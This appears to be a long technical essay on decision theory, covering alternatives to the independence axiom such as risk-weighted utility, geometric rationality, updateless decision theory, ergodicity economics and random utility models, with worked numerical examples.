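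Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory gives an unwelcome answer in such cases. Under a reckless theory, an agent should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, an agent may sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by denying transitivity, so that each trade is an improvement but the last gamble is not better than the first, as in the series of pains from agony to mild pain.

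An upper limit on utility makes a theory timid. Once a life is long enough to be close to the limit, no extra length can make up for another 0.1% risk of death. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. One is that the ranking of two options can depend on remote events that neither option affects. For example, if utility is a bounded function of all the good in history, the value of helping someone today depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

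Gustafsson's charge of fanaticism therefore applies to many expected utility maximisers as well as to lexicographic agents. As the chance of winning a prize shrinks, the maximiser needs an ever larger prize to make the same sacrifice, whereas the lexicographic agent will give up just as much for the same prize. Carlsmith, who is inclined to put an upper limit on utility, can consistently object to both, but he then has to accept a timid theory.

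## When a gamble is judged as a whole

An agent that maximises expected utility never has to consider a gamble as a whole, because the independence axiom lets it rank two lotteries by only the parts that differ. People who reject the axiom think the shared parts can matter to the ranking too.

### The Allais lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Someone chooses between L1 and L2, and then, separately, between L3 and L4:

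- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing;
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing;
- L3: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- L4: $1 million for certain.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak says that most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. In the choice between L1 and L2, they will probably win nothing either way and the chances of winning are nearly equal, so they choose the larger prize. In the choice between L3 and L4, they can have $1 million for certain, and the chance of $5 million does not make up for a 1% risk of winning nothing.

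Each reason sounds sensible, but the two preferences together violate independence. Imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Let Y be a lottery that pays $5 million on ten tickets out of eleven and nothing on the other. On the first eleven tickets, L1 and L3 both amount to playing Y, while L2 and L4 both pay $1 million. On tickets 12 to 100, L1 and L2 pay nothing, while L3 and L4 pay $1 million. By independence, someone who prefers L4 to L3 must prefer a sure $1 million to Y, and so must also prefer L2 to L1.

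No choice of utilities gives L1 a higher expected utility than L2 and also gives L4 a higher expected utility than L3. The first requires 0.1·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0) to be greater than 0.11·u($1M), and the second requires that sum to be smaller than 0.11·u($1M).

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the $0 in L3 comes with regret at having given up a sure million, which makes it a different outcome from the $0 in L1. Buchak instead accepts that the preferences violate the axiom and argues that they are rational.

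### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak thinks expected utility theory leaves out a judgement that agents have to make for themselves. Besides deciding how much they value each outcome and how likely it is, they must decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Two people might value money in the same way and agree on all the probabilities, yet one might think it better to take a guaranteed modest sum and the other a small chance of a fortune.

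To allow for this judgement, Buchak rewrites the formula for expected utility. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The player is sure of at least $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of a further $2. The expected utility is therefore 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2, the same as the usual formula gives.

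In risk-weighted expected utility, a function r of each probability replaces the probability itself:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the gamble above is worth only 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

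This risk function also produces the Allais preferences. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2:

| | Risk-weighted expected utility, with r(p) = p² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1 | 1 |
| L3 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L2 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L1 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. In both choices, the riskier lottery pays $5 million instead of $1 million on ten tickets, and nothing instead of $1 million on ticket 1. The gain on the ten tickets adds r(0.1) × 1 = 0.01 to the lottery's value each time. The loss on ticket 1 subtracts 0.0021 in the choice between L1 and L2, where it lowers the chance of at least $1 million from 0.11 to 0.10, and 0.0199 in the choice between L3 and L4, where it lowers that chance from 1 to 0.99. An expected utility maximiser would subtract 0.01 for the loss in both choices.

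Buchak argues that tickets 12 to 100 can matter even though they pay the same on both sides, because they determine whether ticket 1 is the only way to end up with nothing.

The Allais preferences fit the formula only if r rises more between 0.99 and 1 than between 0.10 and 0.11. Every strictly convex function (one that gets steeper as p increases) satisfies this condition. But the condition compares r over only two short intervals, so we cannot conclude from someone's Allais choices that their risk function is convex throughout.

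At the extremes, an agent considers only the worst outcome if r is zero for every probability below 1, and only the best if r is one for every probability above 0. Whatever the function, a gamble is never worth less than its worst outcome or more than its best, and shifting probability to a better outcome never makes the gamble worse.

Buchak's theory is one of several rank-dependent theories, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. The economist John Quiggin published an early version in 1982. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa later developed one that weights events directly and so needs no probabilities. These theories keep independence only for gambles in which the possible events have the same order when ranked by payoff. The order differs between L2 and L3, since ticket 1 pays more than tickets 12 to 100 in L2 and less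 in L3.

Economists designed many of these models to describe what people do, so the number of models without independence is no evidence that violating it is rational. Buchak does claim that violating it is rational, and she has to defend that claim.

### Caution and diminishing returns

Expected utility theory explains a preference for $50 over a coin toss between $100 and nothing with a concave utility function, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Buchak thinks this explanation fails to distinguish two kinds of people. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing.

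Alice and Bob both prefer the $50 to the coin toss, so an expected utility theorist has to give both a concave utility function. On Buchak's theory, only Alice needs one. Bob's utility can be proportional to money, and his caution comes from his risk function. If that function is r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth $25 to him.

The two explanations of why Bob wants the $50 make different predictions about other bets, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000, so the difference matters even to someone who thinks utility is just a summary of preferences. Suppose an expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. They must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

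This is because the $110 gain must be worth less to them than the $100 loss. If that is true at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh each time they become $210 richer. That value shrinks so quickly that even an unlimited prize adds only a limited amount of utility.

The problem remains even if very rich people would accept the small bet. Buchak reports another of Rabin's results, about someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With wealth of $340,000, this person must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

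Bob can avoid this. With r(½) = ¼ and utility proportional to money, he values an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50, so he turns it down. But he accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

This makes Buchak's theory a better description of Bob, but it does not yet show that he is rational. He agrees that heads and tails are equally likely, yet gives the worse result three times the weight of the better one. Buchak replies that the risk function represents Bob's policy on how to pursue what he wants when he cannot be sure of getting it, rather than a belief or a desire. He is not pessimistic about the coin, and he does not dislike risk as one might dislike noise. Rational people may differ in such policies, just as they may differ in their tastes.

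An agent's beliefs and desires do not seem to settle how to combine them, so someone who insists on r(p) = p needs to argue for it. Long-run arguments do not help much with a choice that Bob faces only once. Other arguments may do better, such as money pumps and the objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that agents whose r(p) differs from p sometimes turn down free information.

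### Fairness and the coin toss

The encyclopedia also compares the risk function to a rule for sharing goods among one's possible future selves. A cautious person gives more weight to the selves for whom things go badly. But when goods are shared among real people, fairness can be a reason to violate independence in a way that Buchak's theory cannot represent.

The economist Peter Diamond described such a case in 1967, in reply to John Harsanyi's argument that a society's preferences should satisfy the expected utility axioms. In one version, a doctor has a single kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than do either, because the toss gives both a chance.

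Independence rules this out. If giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, we can replace Ann with Ben on the heads side of the toss without making it better or worse. The toss then gives the kidney to Ben either way, so it is exactly as good as giving it to him outright.

Risk-weighted expected utility does not justify the doctor's preference for the gamble, because the two outcomes have the same value and a gamble cannot be worth more than its best outcome. On Buchak's theory, a cautious agent may even prefer either of two equally good options to a random choice between them. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, Bob is indifferent between $25 and a coin toss for $100. If a second coin decides which of these he gets, he has a ¼ chance of nothing, a ½ chance of $25 and a ¼ chance of $100. This is worth 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = $18.75, less than the $25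 that each option is worth to him.

To prefer the toss, the doctor needs a rule for assessing each person's prospects before combining them. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, proposes one called "geometric rationality". For two people with equal weight, it means multiplying their expected utilities. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it and Ann gets it with probability p. Ann's expected utility is p and Ben's is 1 − p, so the product is p(1 − p). This is zero if either patient is certain to get the kidney and highest, at ¼, when p is ½.

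A mixture can score higher than either of its parts because Garrabrant's rule averages each patient's utility over the coin toss before multiplying the two. Each patient might win the toss, so both averages are above zero, and so is their product. Multiplying the utilities within each outcome and then averaging would give zero, because one patient always goes without.

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob (not the two bettors above), deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be far better for him and about as good as Boston for her. They agree to move there if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole already favours Bob.

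They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". Some made-up utilities show how multiplying leads to this pattern. Let California be worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
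| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

With California in the plan, switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. Without California, the same switch would lower Bob's utility by two thirds. If the couple added their utilities instead, Boston would have the higher total in both choices. Its lead would be one fifth as large with California in the plan, because the fallback would then have only a 20% chance of mattering.

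The rule requires a meaningful zero for each person's utilities, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't provide. Adding 10 to all of Alice's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but the two plans then score 100.04 and 103.2, and the couple choose Boston as their fallback after all. John Nash's theory of bargaining, which uses the same product, sets the zero at what each party would get without an agreement. The couple would have to settle what that is before they could say which plan is fair.

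Some readers objected that a couple is not an agent, and that a fair procedure for two people need not reflect the preferences of any one mind. Others suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant assumes that adequate compensation is impossible, which is plausible for a decision this large. He also thinks a single person might treat their own competing preferences the way the couple treats Alice's and Bob's.

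Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, describes a case in which two AIs might agree to a lottery even if neither values fairness. One wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. They would rather merge than fight. But if the merged AI maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a successor that chooses between the goals at random. As one reader pointed out, though, they could toss a coin first and then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. The agreement would still need a lottery, but the successor would not have to violate independence.

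How convincing these cases are depends on whether having a chance is worth anything to someone who then loses. If Bob's offer falls through, he ends up in the city he likes less, while Alice gets her first choice. Someone who cares only about how people's lives actually go will think Bob has received nothing in return. But anyone who thinks Ben has no complaint after losing a fair toss already accepts that having had a chance can matter.

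### Caring about what did not happen

Suppose the doctor tosses the coin and Ann wins. If the doctor now considers only the remaining options, giving Ann the kidney is again worse than tossing a coin, so the doctor should toss again, and the same reasoning applies after every toss. To justify stopping, the doctor must give weight to the fact that Ben had a chance, even though that chance has passed.

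Garrabrant's couple face the same problem if Bob does not get the offer. If they considered only the two remaining cities, they would pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. They refuse because they still count the possible worlds in which Bob went to California.

Agents like this are called updateless. Before observing anything, an updateless agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. It judges the policy by all its possible results, weighted by their original probabilities. Its observations determine which part of the policy it carries out, but it still cares about the possibilities they rule out. This closely resembles resolute choice, except that an updateless agent follows not only a plan it actually made but also the plan it would have made if it had thought about the matter in advance.

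The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a completely honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn about the deal only after the coin has landed tails. The deal will never be repeated, so paying cannot earn you anything later.

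Once the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory, the two main theories of how an agent's choices bear on its prospects, both recommend refusing. Updateless decision theory recommends paying.

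A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Paying now has no effect on Omega's prediction about the other result, so an agent who ignores that result refuses and gets nothing. An agent who cares about both results pays and ends up $9,900 richer either way.

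A commenter on Nesov's essay objected that there might just as well be a being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. The best policy then depends on how likely one is to meet each being. If No-mega has probability p and Omega 1 − p, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better as long as p is below about a third. This calculation still compares whole policies, so the objection does not refute updatelessness. But the answer now depends on probabilities from before Omega appeared, and it is hard to say what those should be.

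In 2022 Garrabrant said that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where it observes something else. He thinks utility theory is based on a mistake if a rational agent can keep caring about those worlds. Kendiukhov (2026) discusses this view at length in *On The Independence Axiom*.

The claim fits the main arguments for independence well. Someone who argues that tea must beat coffee on heads, whatever happens on tails, is judging each branch as if it were the only one. The money pumps rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent should ignore whatever can no longer happen. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that agents who follow their plans and satisfy a condition like separability must satisfy independence.

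However, the failure of an argument for independence does not give an agent a reason to violate it. Someone who pays Omega because of the $4,950 expected value may be maximising expected utility over policies. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay similarly pointed out that updateless decision theory still satisfies independence when it compares policies. Garrabrant's couple violate the axiom because they multiply their expected utilities. Updatelessness explains why they keep to their plan, but it gives them no reason to multiply.

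Caring about other branches counts directly against the axiom in one setting. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) points out that the axiom makes sense when the probabilities are about what the world is like, but seems not to when they are about who or where in the world one is. Suppose a machine will copy someone, and each copy will then learn a language. The person may prefer French to Spanish for a single copy, but want the second copy to learn Spanish if the first learns French. If we treat the two copies as equally likely answers to "which one will I be?", their languages look like the prizes for heads and tails in a coin flip. The usual defence of independence is that nobody receives the prizes on both branches, but that defence does not apply here because both copies exist. Dai says in a comment on Kendiukhov's essay that updateless decision theory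 grew partly out of this problem.

### The argument from growth rates

Kendiukhov also argues against independence in a different way, using ergodicity economics, a research programme founded by the physicist Ole Peters. Peters thinks people should maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth, not its average over all possible outcomes. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) illustrates the difference with a repeated coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails.

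On average, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round. After 100 tosses, a $100 stake is worth about $13,150 on average, but only about 52 cents if half the tosses are heads. The average is high because a few very lucky players win huge sums.

A player who stakes only part of their wealth can do better. If they stake a quarter of it each round, a head multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9. One head and one tail together give a gain of 1.25%, or about 0.6% a round, and no other fraction gives faster long-run growth. Gamblers call choosing the stake that maximises long-run growth the Kelly criterion. It is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

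But maximising expected log wealth is a case of maximising expected utility, with u equal to the logarithm, so the Kelly criterion is no argument against independence. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two for an investor who divides their money between shares and a safe asset. To maximise growth, the investor should put a fraction (μ − r)/σ² in shares, where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the safe return and σ is the volatility of shares. For a standard family of utility functions, the fraction that maximises expected utility is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures aversion to risk. The two fractions are equal only when γ is 1, which is log utility. If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximiser puts everything in shares and an investor with γ = 2 puts in half.

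Toda also recalls that the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson warned in 1974 against replacing an investor's own utility function with the logarithm for the sake of long-run growth. Their warning seems right, because fast growth is a sensible goal for many investors but not the only one. For example, someone with $100 who needs $150 tonight for a life-saving drug should toss the coin, even though repeated tossing would ruin them.

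Kendiukhov replies that growth-maximisers do not always use the logarithm. Peters and Adamou show that the right function depends on how wealth changes over time. It is the logarithm if gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and wealth itself if they are fixed sums. Suppose a growth-maximiser with $100 is offered an equal chance of winning $50 or losing $40. If later bets will scale with their wealth, they use the logarithm and decline. If every later bet will also be for $50 or $40, and they can keep playing while in debt, they accept because they gain $5 a round on average. They seem to value the same gamble differently in the two settings.

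The agent still maximises expected utility in each setting, so any violation of independence has to come from comparing gambles across settings. Even then, the agent's preferences may not have changed. A player who cares about long-run growth regards $150 that they will keep staking proportionally and $150 that they will use for fixed bets as different outcomes, so the two verdicts may concern different lotteries.

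To get a violation, Kendiukhov mixes each of two gambles with a shared component. He says the agent should evaluate the whole mixture by the logarithm of wealth if that component is a process of proportional growth, and by wealth itself if it is one of fixed gains. The agent's preference between the two gambles can then reverse depending on the shared component. But only one component of a mixture happens on any one path, so a player who ends up with one of the two gambles will see their wealth grow according to that gamble alone. It is hard to see why someone who cares about growth along the path they actually follow should choose the function based on a component that doesn't happen on that path.

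Comparisons across settings may be a bigger problem for other axioms than for independence. One commenter argued that growth-maximisers have incomplete preferences, because no single function suits both proportional and fixed bets. Kendiukhov suggested applying a different function to each, but the results are then in different units, such as 5% a round and $5 a round. Another commenter proposed ranking any steady proportional growth above any fixed gain, because proportional growth always overtakes eventually, and comparing rates only within each kind. That rule is lexicographic, like the candy lover's, so it may violate continuity.

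Kendiukhov also describes growth-maximisers as resolute, because they choose a strategy for the whole future and keep to it. But expected utility maximisers keep to their plans too. As a commenter pointed out, to support this claim he would need a case where a growth-maximiser, reconsidering halfway through, would prefer to depart from the plan but carries it out anyway. A player with log utility who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss never wants to depart from the plan, because a quarter is still the best stake after any run of heads or tails.

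The essay also uses growth rates to explain why people prefer urns with known probabilities to urns with unknown ones. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, with probability p of winning, has a growth rate of p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f). For a fixed stake, this is linear in p, so uncertainty about p does not change the average growth rate. Kendiukhov is wrong to say that the growth rate is concave in p and that uncertainty must therefore lower its average. His second explanation, that someone who knows what is in the urn can adjust their stake to the true odds, is sound. But an expected utility maximiser with log utility would want to know the urn's contents for the same reason.

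## When the utility of an outcome is itself random

In the models so far, the value of an outcome is fixed, even when it takes several numbers to express. But someone offered a job abroad may not know how much they would enjoy it, and a diner may want fish one evening and steak the next. We can describe such cases by treating an outcome's utility as a random variable, which takes different values with different probabilities.

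Whether random utility conflicts with maximising expected utility depends on where the randomness comes from. An agent that doesn't know its own fixed utility function, or that expects to discover its tastes before it has to choose, can still maximise expected utility. But if its utility function changes from one choice to the next, its choices may not fit any single function. And if it cannot decide which function to use, it may prefer to randomise, which violates the independence axiom.

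### A utility function the agent does not know

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs, A and B. They think they have one of two utility functions, each with probability ½:

| | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Job B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Job B has the higher average, so the person should choose it. The same method works for lotteries, because averaging a lottery's two expected utilities gives the same number as taking its expected utility under the average of the two functions. The person therefore acts as if they had a single utility function that assigns 0.5 to A and 1 to B, and their preferences satisfy all four axioms.

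The answer changes if we multiply the first function by ten. Job A then has an average of 5 and job B still has an average of 1, so A ranks higher. Yet the new function represents the same preferences, because vNM utilities have no fixed unit. Changing a function's zero doesn't affect the ranking, since it adds the same amount to every option's average. But to average the functions, the person must know how a difference on one compares with a difference on the other. The same problem of finding a common scale arises when adding up two people's utilities.

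One way to find a common scale is to ask how likely the first function would have to be for the two jobs to be equally good. With the numbers in the table, the answer is 2/3, because ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ × 2. If the first function is multiplied by ten, the answer is 1/6. Someone who cannot answer the question has no common scale, only a set of utility functions that rank the jobs differently, and so has a preferential gap between A and B.

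Another method is to set the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 on each function. The two jobs then tie at 0.5. But suppose a third job has a utility of 0 on the first function and 4 on the second. Job B is now only halfway up the second scale, so its average falls to 0.25 and job A beats it, although nothing about A or B has changed. Setting the scale by the best and worst of all possible outcomes avoids this, but it assumes that the same amount is at stake on both functions.

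An agent that is unsure of its utility function may learn more about it over time. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, states a condition that separates such learning from a real change in taste. If the agent is only learning, its utility today must equal the average of the utilities it expects to have later. Suppose someone thinks living by the sea is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to them, so they value it at 6. A long visit may raise or lower that value, but they cannot expect it to rise on average, because then they should have raised it already. A child who dislikes coffee but expects to like it in ten years violates this condition, so the child expects a change of taste.

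### Tastes the agent will discover later

Some choices come in two stages. A diner books a restaurant in the morning and orders in the evening, by which time they know what they want. Suppose they are equally likely to want fish or steak, and a dish is worth 1 if they want it and 0 if they don't. A restaurant that serves only fish or only steak is then worth 0.5. One that serves both is worth 1, because the diner will always get the dish they want.

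In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979), the economist David Kreps showed how uncertainty about future tastes can explain such preferences. Kreps's diner never prefers a shorter menu to a longer one that includes it, but may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who knows what they will want values a menu only for its best dish, so for them the combined menu is no better than the better of the two.

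Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use a later version of the model in which the items on a menu are lotteries. The value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ μ(s) · max U_s(x).

The sum is over the possible tastes s, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. Here μ(s) is the probability of taste s, and U_s is the agent's utility function if it turns out to have that taste.

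This is ordinary expected utility, with menus as the outcomes. If going hungry is worth 0, the diner would rather take a 60% chance of a table at the restaurant that serves both dishes than a guaranteed table at the fish restaurant, because the expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Their preferences over such gambles satisfy all four axioms. The uncertainty about tastes affects only how much each menu is worth.

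The common-scale problem returns when someone else tries to work out the diner's tastes from the restaurants they book. The diner might want fish half the time and steak the other half, with each worth 1 when wanted. Or they might want fish a tenth of the time, when it is worth 5, and steak the rest of the time, when it is worth 5/9. Both descriptions value each single-dish restaurant at 0.5 and the full menu at 1. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of menu choice therefore cannot separate beliefs from tastes.

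Ahn and Sarver solve this by also observing what the diner orders. If the diner orders fish on half of all evenings, the first description is right. Orders alone are not enough, because they show how often the diner wants fish but not how much it matters to them. Together, the two kinds of choice determine the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities. This method assumes that the diner correctly predicts their own orders. Other economists assume that money has the same utility whatever the agent's taste, which provides a common unit.

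The two kinds of choice may also fail to match. A diner who pays extra for a menu with fish but always orders steak has either misjudged their tastes or values having a choice for its own sake. Another diner might give no weight to fish when booking but order it half the time, having overlooked one of their tastes. Ahn and Sarver show that if an agent only pays for options it has some chance of choosing, its behaviour fits a model in which it foresees some of its tastes correctly and overlooks any others.

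Preferring larger menus does not by itself show that an agent averages over its future tastes. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon prove that any utility function that never ranks a menu below one of its subsets also fits an agent that is extremely pessimistic about its future tastes.

### A new utility function at each choice

The diner could plan for both tastes because they valued the menu before knowing which taste they would have. In a random utility model, the agent need not value its options before its tastes are settled. Each time it chooses, it draws a utility function from a probability distribution and takes the option with the highest utility under that function. Its tastes may really vary, or an observer may not know what causes them to change. The same model can describe a group of people with different fixed tastes, each of whom chooses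 once.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the classic version in 1927. Each option's momentary value follows a normal distribution, and the agent chooses the option whose value is higher at that moment. If the average values of A and B are m_A and m_B, then

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B)/s), where s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The standard deviations of the two values are σ_A and σ_B, their correlation is ρ, and the standard deviation of their difference is s. When A's average value is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the agent chooses A 76% of the time if the values are independent and 99% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

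The correlation matters because the utilities of similar options rise and fall together. Someone's interest in buying a phone may vary greatly from day to day, but if two phones are identical except that one is cheaper, they will nearly always choose the cheaper one. He and Natenzon (2023) generalise Thurstone's model to use the observable attributes of the options.

The best-known rival to Thurstone's model, proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, doesn't account for how similar the options are. Each option has a positive score, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total score on the menu. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, Luce's model gives all three options the same probability, so the commuter takes the train only a third of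 the time. On Thurstone's model, the values of the two buses can be perfectly correlated, in which case the commuter still takes the train half the time and one of the buses the other half.

Neither model requires the random utilities to be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer added this requirement in *Random expected utility* (2006). They proved that an agent's choices among lotteries fit a probability distribution over vNM utility functions if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

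- *Monotonicity*, also called regularity: adding a lottery to the menu never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there.
- *Linearity*: mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the choice probabilities.
- *Extremeness*: the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- *Mixture continuity*: the choice probabilities change continuously as the proportions of a mixture change.

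Linearity is the independence axiom for random choice. Extremeness holds because, under a vNM utility function, a coin toss between A and B never has higher utility than the better of the two. The toss can at most tie with them, and the theory assumes that the agent's tie-breaking satisfies the same conditions.

Many experimenters take the simpler approach of adding a random error to each lottery's expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that this is a different theory. If every lottery has its own independent error, the value of a mixture is almost never the average of the values of its parts, so each draw violates independence. An agent with such errors might even choose $9 over $10, which an agent that draws a vNM utility function never does if every function it might draw gives more money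 a higher utility.

The two theories also make different predictions about scaled-down gambles. Suppose the expected utility of A is 1 higher than that of B, and the difference between their errors is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent then chooses A 84% of the time. If the agent has only a ¼ chance of playing whichever lottery it chooses, the gap in expected utility shrinks to ¼ but the errors stay the same size, so it chooses A only 60% of the time. An observer might mistake this change for a violation of independence like the ones Allais described, although the average utility function satisfies the axiom. If the agent instead draws a vNM utility function each time, the frequency stays at 84% because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

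Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend saying that an agent prefers A to B if it chooses A more than half the time. In this example, the agent prefers A to B both before and after the scaling, as independence requires.

### More likely to be better, or better on average

This way of reading preferences from choices can produce a cycle even if every draw is transitive. Suppose an agent draws one of these rankings each time it chooses, all with equal probability:

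| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A | B | C |
| Second ranking | B | C | A |
| Third ranking | C | A | B |

The agent chooses A over B two times in three, whenever it draws the first or third ranking. It also chooses B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. No single utility function can represent this cycle. Yet if each ranking comes from a vNM utility function, the agent maximises expected utility at every choice.

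The pattern is the same as Condorcet's voting cycle, with draws in place of voters. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gets the same frequencies from three equal groups of people, where each group has a different one of these rankings and its members always keep to it. Someone who sees only the overall frequencies cannot tell whether individual tastes vary over time or people differ from one another.

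An agent that averaged over the three rankings would not have cyclic preferences. If each draw gives the best option a utility of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, all three options have a mean utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. The option with the highest mean utility can therefore differ from the one most likely to be better.

In Thurstone's model, the option with the higher mean utility is always the one more likely to turn out better, because the difference between two normal values is symmetric around its mean. In other models, these can be different options. Suppose the usual dish at a restaurant is always worth 5, while the special is worth 6 nine times out of ten but makes the diner ill the rest of the time, which is worth −20. The special is better 90% of the time, but its mean utility is only 3.4, so a diner who has to order before knowing how it will turn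 out should choose the usual dish.

Choosing whichever option is more likely to be better is appealing because it requires no common scale. Multiplying one of the possible utility functions by ten changes the options' mean utilities but not the probability that each option is better. The rule also satisfies independence if all the functions are vNM utilities, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of them a function ranks higher. But the rule ignores how much better one option is than the other, and with the three rankings above it leads to cyclic preferences. An agent without a common scale can therefore use it to avoid gaps in its preferences, but only by giving up transitivity.

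Random utility limits how strong a cycle of frequencies can be. At most two of the three claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can hold in any transitive ranking, so the frequencies of these three choices cannot add up to more than 200%. The three rankings above reach that limit. In an example from Si, an agent chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. It therefore chooses C over A 40% of the time, and the total is 220%. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce these choices, but a person with a fixed ranking could make them if A and C were particularly hard to compare.

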